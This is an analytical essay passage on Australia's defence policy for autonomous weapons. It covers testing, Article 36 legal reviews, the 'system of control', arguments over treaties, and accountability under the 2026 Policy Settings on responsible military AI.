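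In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal* (2026), Kanaka Sai Jagarlamudi and three colleagues explain that an autonomous machine's awareness of its surroundings depends on data from its sensors, from ground control and from other machines. They report that researchers have done little work on expanding this awareness without compromising the machine's other functions. A machine may have data from all three sources in a trial but lose much of it in combat, so testers need to see how it behaves when data is missing.

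In March, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) made testing and evaluation a main control on AI, but gave no detail on how Defence would test military systems. In November, Ferguson (2026) was still asking in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain* how anyone could validate the many autonomous systems on the market.

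Defence may have better evidence than it has made public. In 2018 the Australian Army listed testing criteria among several issues, some of which it could discuss only at a higher classification. Some secrecy is justified because a published list of a machine's failures would help an enemy defeat it, but secrecy means the public has to trust the testers as well as the machine.

### The politics of trust

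The main objection in *Trusting technology to wage war* is that military organisations use the language of trust to get new weapons accepted, which centres discussion on how to build a trustworthy machine and pushes aside the political question of whom the military will use it against and why. Better testing would not answer this objection. The article builds on the work of Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war, and has even made it more violent, because people treat ethics as separate from politics.

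The article finds an assumption in the documents that trustworthy machines are coming. The Navy writes that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", and an Army diagram of future technology ends in "Trusted Autonomy". It also finds that the documents treat trustworthy and ethical machines as much the same thing, and that they contrast responsible democracies with less scrupulous enemies. Vine, for example, writes that authoritarian governments will approach trust differently and that terrorists may accept more civilian harm.

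Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. The article concentrates on documents that discuss trust, particularly alongside ethics, so it was likely to find the two together. It also notes that the Army does not openly link them. The criticism that the documents take trust for granted does not fit Vine well, since he warns that trust may be misplaced and admits that Defence does not yet know how to verify learning machines. The article acknowledges that it has not shown that this language affects military practice or policy decisions.

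The documents' limited purpose is a partial defence. They guide the design and purchase of equipment, so they need not justify a future war. The government decides whether to go to war and against whom. But the criticism is fair where equipment can affect that decision. The Army acknowledged in 2018 that governments might be more willing to wage war if fewer of their own people were at risk, and wrote that its strategy "does not seek to address these issues". In 2022 it mentioned the same concern, but responded only that it needed to stay engaged in a changing environment.

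Vine's call for an "open and transparent dialogue" with the public does not seem to answer the objection. He introduces it by remarking that science fiction has shaped the debate about the dangers, and he wants the dialogue to build trust in the benefits and lawful use of these machines. This sounds more like a campaign to inform people than a discussion that could change Defence's plans. A more open dialogue would let the public ask which uses Australia should rule out and who would suffer from mistakes. Assaad and colleagues raise the second question, and warn that in war innocent people too often suffer the consequences.

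The political question also affects the technical one, because Vine judges trustworthiness across a range of scenarios that somebody has to choose. Testing a machine against warships in open ocean does not give Defence the same reason to trust it in a city, so testers need to know where the government might send it and against whom.

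## Law, ethics and responsibility: what the documents promise and what they leave open

Lawyers face much the same difficulty as testers. They have to decide whether Australian forces could lawfully use a new weapon, which depends on how the weapon behaves, where the forces will use it and against whom.

### What an Article 36 review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from study and development to acquisition and adoption, so reviewers can ask for changes before Defence commits to a purchase. Vine writes that a review also considers the public interest, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

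A review covers the weapon and the ways a state expects to use it, but doesn't authorise individual attacks. A soldier can still murder a prisoner with a rifle that passed its review. Other rules govern attacks. Article 57 of the same Protocol, for example, requires forces to take precautions to protect civilians, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commentators sometimes confuse weapons reviews with the rules on attacks, as The Strategist did.

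Autonomous weapons make the two harder to separate, because designers build into the weapon some of the judgements a soldier would otherwise make during an attack. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, compares this with reviewing ordinary ammunition, where testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, reviewers also have to decide whether the software recognises permitted targets well enough and whether it can call off a strike when something else enters the area the warhead would damage. Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate, so the government has to choose one.

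A weapon that learns after its legal review may no longer behave as it did when lawyers approved it. The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 Policy Settings require personnel to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether a weapon containing AI needs a review, and at which stages of its life. This allows for repeated reviews, but the policy does not specify how large a software change should trigger one.

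### The system of control

Australia explained its Article 36 process to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2018. In 2019 it submitted a second paper on its "system of control", the layers of law, design, training, orders and review that regulate its use of force. According to Vine, Australia wrote both papers to show that existing law was sufficient, so it was arguing for a diplomatic position as well as describing how Defence works.

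Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, counts nine stages in the system. It begins with the government's strategic priorities, which guide what the military buys. Testing and legal review come before a weapon enters service. Rules of engagement and targeting directives then limit its use in a particular operation, and evaluation afterwards feeds lessons back into the other stages. Even a rifle passes through such controls before a soldier fires it.

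Under this approach, human control does not always require a human decision at the moment of attack. Sanders explains that a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with nobody involved after the decision to deploy it, if its design and the limits on its deployment were adequate. If the weapon could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, programmers or commanders could block it from attacks that required that judgement, for example by allowing it to attack only warships in waters closed to civilian traffic.

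Sanders sees two risks in the system. It largely describes what a modern military already does, so Defence could adopt it without changing anything. Spreading control across many people also makes it easier for each to assume that somebody else has checked the law. She still considers it useful, but wants Australia to set a legal standard for each stage and decide which judgements a machine may make.

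The Royal Australian Navy's strategy uses "system of control" in two senses. In one passage, it means the legal and military process that regulates force. Elsewhere, it means the technology that directs uncrewed vehicles and protects the Navy's data. Good software for directing vehicles would not show that the legal process works.

### What each document promises

| Document | Legal promise |
|---|---|
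| The 2018 Army strategy | All weapons the Army develops and deploys will comply with Australia's obligations under international law |
| The Navy strategy | The Navy will operate all weapons lawfully and will not deploy one that is incapable of lawful use; its other machines must also be able to operate lawfully |
| The Concept | Australia reviews new and existing capabilities for compliance with domestic and international law |
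| The 2022 Army strategy | The same promise as in 2018, with reviews of new weapons "irrespective of autonomy" |

The Navy's promise is the most definite, but it rules out few weapons because few are incapable of any lawful use. A torpedo that could not tell a warship from a ferry might still be lawful in an area with no ferries. The promise would keep it out of service only if the Navy could find no lawful use for it. Article 36 is broader because it also covers weapons that would be unlawful in only some circumstances. Civilian safety therefore depends heavily on the limits that reviewers attach to a weapon's use and on whether commanders follow them.

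The Australian Government's *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), on military AI, has since extended the Navy's promise to every military capability.

### Existing law or new rules

Vine reports that in 2020 Australia considered existing international humanitarian law sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons and any ban premature. He notes that the UN expert group had affirmed that this law applies fully to all weapon systems. But a law can apply to a weapon without regulating it adequately, and states that agree the law applies still disagree about whether it is adequate.

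The argument for relying on existing law instead of a new ban is that the law already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. A weapon that cannot be used within those limits is already unlawful to use, and a ban written too early might rule out machines that would later protect civilians.

Supporters of new rules reply that general duties leave each state to decide how much human control is enough, usually through reviews that it need not publish. In *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, the Australian campaign group SafeGround calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target human beings, and regulate the rest. Such a treaty could still allow a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles.

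Other states have shown more support for human control than for a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 36 submissions to the UN Secretary-General that backed a standard of human control and 12 that referred to the need to prohibit weapons that target people. The group campaigns for a treaty, so it had no reason to understate support for a ban.

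Vine also has a practical reason for caution about new law. He tells equipment developers to make sure their work does not affect Australia's negotiating position in ways that would limit Defence's future capability. Australia therefore has an interest in keeping its options open, whatever it thinks the law needs. This interest is a reason to examine Australia's legal argument closely, although it does not make the argument wrong.

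In its August 2025 submission, the Australian Government left lethal autonomous weapons to the expert group in Geneva and recommended addressing other military uses of AI in existing international forums. It strongly advocated legal reviews and had held three annual workshops on them for experts. Foreign Minister Penny Wong went further the following month, telling the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*). But Byrne argues that the government seems unwilling to limit autonomous weapons.

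Whether Wong's principle conflicts with the system of control depends on what counts as the decision. A weapon that selects its own targets is compatible with the principle if the commander makes the decision by launching it into a defined area, but not if somebody has to decide about each person it might kill. Australia would need to say which it means before weapons designers could apply the principle.

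The Geneva conference that reviews the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Because the conference works by consensus, one state can block a proposal that most others support. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks among the 128 countries will continue until 2028.

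It is unclear whether Australia changed its position at the conference. But it has left the subject to the Geneva forum, which may produce no binding rules for years. In the meantime, any limits beyond existing law will have to come from Australia's own policies and reviews.

### How the Army's text on ethics changed

The Army rewrote much of its discussion of ethics between the two editions of its strategy.

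| Subject | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim in the foreword | "ethically leverage emerging technology" | "leverage emerging technology" |
| Section title | "Ethics, Morals and Legal Aspects" | "Responsible, Legal and Policy" |
| Issues to keep in mind | "ethical, moral and legal issues" | "the responsible use of RAS technologies" |
| Problems to address | "many moral challenges" | "many challenges, especially the legal and ethical issues" |
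| Article 36 reviews | "an important component" of compliance | "an essential component", within the system of control |
| International discussions | UN talks on autonomous weapons | The same talks, and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| Rules of engagement, responsibility for failures and testing | For the implementation plan, with some matters classified | For exploration during development |

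The 2018 edition also listed "more moral algorithms" among the possible benefits of better decision-making tools. The Australian Army dropped that phrase in 2022, along with the passage on the human's place in the decision cycle.

These edits shift the emphasis from morality to responsible use and compliance, but they don't prove that the Army cared less about ethics. The words "ethical" and "moral" remain in the 2022 list of factors on which the strategy depends. "Responsible" AI had also become common language among governments, so the editors may just have adopted the usual term. Removing the passage about the decision cycle matters more than changing the title, because that passage identified a specific problem for the Army to solve.

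The second edition also includes "Explore and Shape RAS Policy/Law" among its seven lines of effort, which aims to support legal and ethical frameworks, and makes RICO responsible for exploring the law and policy involved. This may not have been entirely new, since in 2018 the Australian Army set out its lines of effort in a diagram and did not describe them individually in the text.

Under the 2022 line of effort, the Army will follow the rules that apply to its machines and help to shape those rules. It wants regulations to be "fit for purpose within the Army operational context", and expects its experiments to inform policy and law. Soldiers who have tested a machine may notice problems that lawyers would miss. But an organisation that wants to field a machine has a reason to prefer rules that permit it, so somebody outside the Army needs to make the final decision.

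The Army's 2022 strategy promises to support ethical frameworks, so it is surprising that its endnotes do not cite *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the Defence Science and Technology Group published in 2021. The Army may have used the report without citing it. Vine lists the report among his sources, with the date 2020.

### Whether robots make war more likely

Neither of the Australian Army's strategies answers the concern that governments may be more willing to wage war when fewer people are involved in the fighting. The Army set this concern aside in 2018. In 2022 it replied that it needed to stay engaged, but this reply is about the Army's place in policy discussions, not a government's decision to fight.

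One of the main benefits all four documents claim is that machines would put fewer Australians at risk of death. This also creates a problem, because it would weaken one of the political reasons not to use force, even though the people on the other side may face as much danger as before.

The Army offers no evidence on whether the effect would be large, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be. A government also has to consider retaliation, money and its allies, and an opponent with missiles can kill Australians far from the robots. A government might face less pressure to retaliate after losing an uncrewed vessel than after losing a crew. Missiles and remotely piloted aircraft already let states attack at little risk to their own forces, so the concern does not depend on autonomy.

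### A duty to prefer machines

Vine, drawing on a 2020 paper by J. Balme, suggests that the law may eventually require states to use machines in place of people, though he calls this only "arguably foreseeable". The argument needs three premises. Vine states only the second and implies the others.

1. International humanitarian law requires forces to take care in choosing how to attack, so as to limit harm to civilians.
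2. Machines will at some point comply with that law better than human operators when planning and carrying out attacks.
3. When one means of attack complies better than another, a state must use it.

It would follow that states must prefer the machines.

The first premise is sound, since Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods. The second treats compliance as a single skill, but a machine might recognise tanks better than any soldier and still judge poorly whether destroying one justifies the danger to a nearby family. Sanders points out that the value of a strike changes with the military situation, the time and the place, so this judgement is not a mathematical calculation.

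Performance also varies with the setting. Suppose a human crew wrongly attacks civilian vessels in 5 of every 1,000 engagements, both in open water and near a port, while a machine does so in 1 of every 1,000 in open water and 20 of every 1,000 near a port. Any duty to prefer the machine in open water would become a duty to prefer the crew near the port. Defence would need reliable figures for both settings, but it has not yet solved the problem of verifying machines that learn.

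The third premise is too strong. The law requires precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, which is less than a duty to buy and use the most accurate weapon. A narrower, more plausible premise is that a commander who has both options and expects the same military result from each should choose the one likely to harm fewer civilians.

Even then, the better option may be a person using a machine. A system that warns an operator about civilians in a building could prevent more mistakes than the operator or the system would alone. Vine himself requires machines to make assessments that help people comply with the law. To establish a duty to remove the person, he would have to show that the machine does better alone than with human supervision.

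Some people object to machines taking human life, however accurate the machines are. On this view, the decision to kill should rest with somebody who can understand what a death means, and a program that matches sensor data to a target description has no such understanding. Vine acknowledges these "purely moral objections" and responds that societies must also consider the ethics of sending people into danger when a machine could do the job. This is a serious consideration, but it does not answer the objection, because a remotely controlled weapon also keeps the operator out of danger while leaving the decision to kill with a person.

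A better reply to the moral objection is that requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths if people make more mistakes than machines. Anyone who holds the objection then has to say how many additional deaths it would justify. Mines and some missiles also kill without anyone considering the particular victim, so the objection may also apply to weapons that states have used for generations, though some of its supporters would accept that.

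Vine's own description of an Article 36 review might also make the moral objection legally relevant. If reviewers must consider the principles of humanity and public conscience, widespread revulsion at machines that select people to kill could count against a weapon even if it performed well. Lawyers disagree about whether these principles alone can prohibit a weapon.

### Who answers for a mistake

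Both Army strategies assign responsibility for the behaviour of the Army's machines to the government, which the 2018 strategy calls the Commonwealth and the 2022 strategy calls the Australian Government. This is consistent with international law, under which a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If an autonomous weapon sank a fishing boat because its software mistook the boat for a warship, the victims' country could complain to the Australian government, but assigning responsibility to the government does not identify the person who should have prevented the mistake.

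The Royal Australian Navy keeps responsibility for machine decisions with human command. Vine is more specific and makes the commander, with technical advice from Defence, responsible for how the machine operates. He does not explain who is responsible if that advice is wrong, when the fault might lie with a tester, a supplier or the official who accepted the machine into service.

Vine discusses these duties under the heading "Command Responsibility". In international criminal law, the term usually refers to a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This meaning does not fit the fishing boat case well, because a machine cannot commit a crime and a commander who reasonably relied on faulty test results may not have committed one either.

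The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 Policy Settings address part of this gap by requiring an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI capability. This officer is accountable for the capability at its current stage of life, so the role passes to someone else as the capability moves from purchase into service. Officials must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to their successor. The officer remains accountable for delegated tasks, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

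An investigator looking into the lost fishing boat could therefore use written records to trace who accepted the weapon's known weaknesses. This addresses Sanders's concern that everybody will leave the law to somebody else. But being accountable within Defence is different from being guilty of a crime, and the policy does not set out what happens to an officer who carelessly accepts a risk.

The 2026 policy also complicates Vine's division of duties, in which the commander chooses the level of human control for each mission. The policy requires the Accountable Officer to ensure that an appropriate "control model" applies, and its examples of such officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. Perhaps the officer will approve a range of settings and the commander will choose among them, but the policy leaves this unclear. That could matter if each later says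 that the other chose the setting.

### The 2026 Policy Settings

The policy requires AI to be lawful under domestic and international law, including human rights law. AI must also follow five principles, which cover accountability, bias and unintended harm, explainability, effects on people, and reliability and security. Defence must manage the risks of AI through controls proportionate to the likely and potential consequences.

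These requirements apply from research to decommissioning and cover office software as well as weapons. The Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, follows its own framework. The controls are layers of policy, training, testing and later evaluation. They resemble the "system of control", although the policy does not use that name. The policy's list of related documents omits all four robotics documents and the 2021 ethics report.

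When Sanders wrote in 2024, Australia had not yet published its principles for responsible military AI, so the policy fills one of the gaps she identified. But the standards she wanted are still missing. The policy sets no pass mark for tests and does not specify who should carry them out. It requires traceable links between a system's inputs and outputs, but does not explain how a large neural network could meet that requirement. It also gives no timetable for implementing the requirements.

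Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A single error rate could not suit both a program that orders spare parts and one that identifies targets, and detailed rules would soon be out of date. Defence says it will adapt its existing governance or create new mechanisms as needed, and that its AI centre will develop ways to check compliance. But the argument for flexibility is weakest for weapons, where Defence could set stricter minimum requirements without imposing them on office software.

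Outside scrutiny depends on parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and other existing bodies. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* describes an earlier inquiry in which the Law and Future of War Research Group called Defence's management of AI policy "confused and convoluted". The group asked for more public consultation and for clarity about who was responsible for the policy. The 2026 document partly meets the second request by giving the AI centre a central role in governance. But it does not require Defence to publish the results of its legal reviews or the names of Accountable Officers, so Parliament will have to ask for them.
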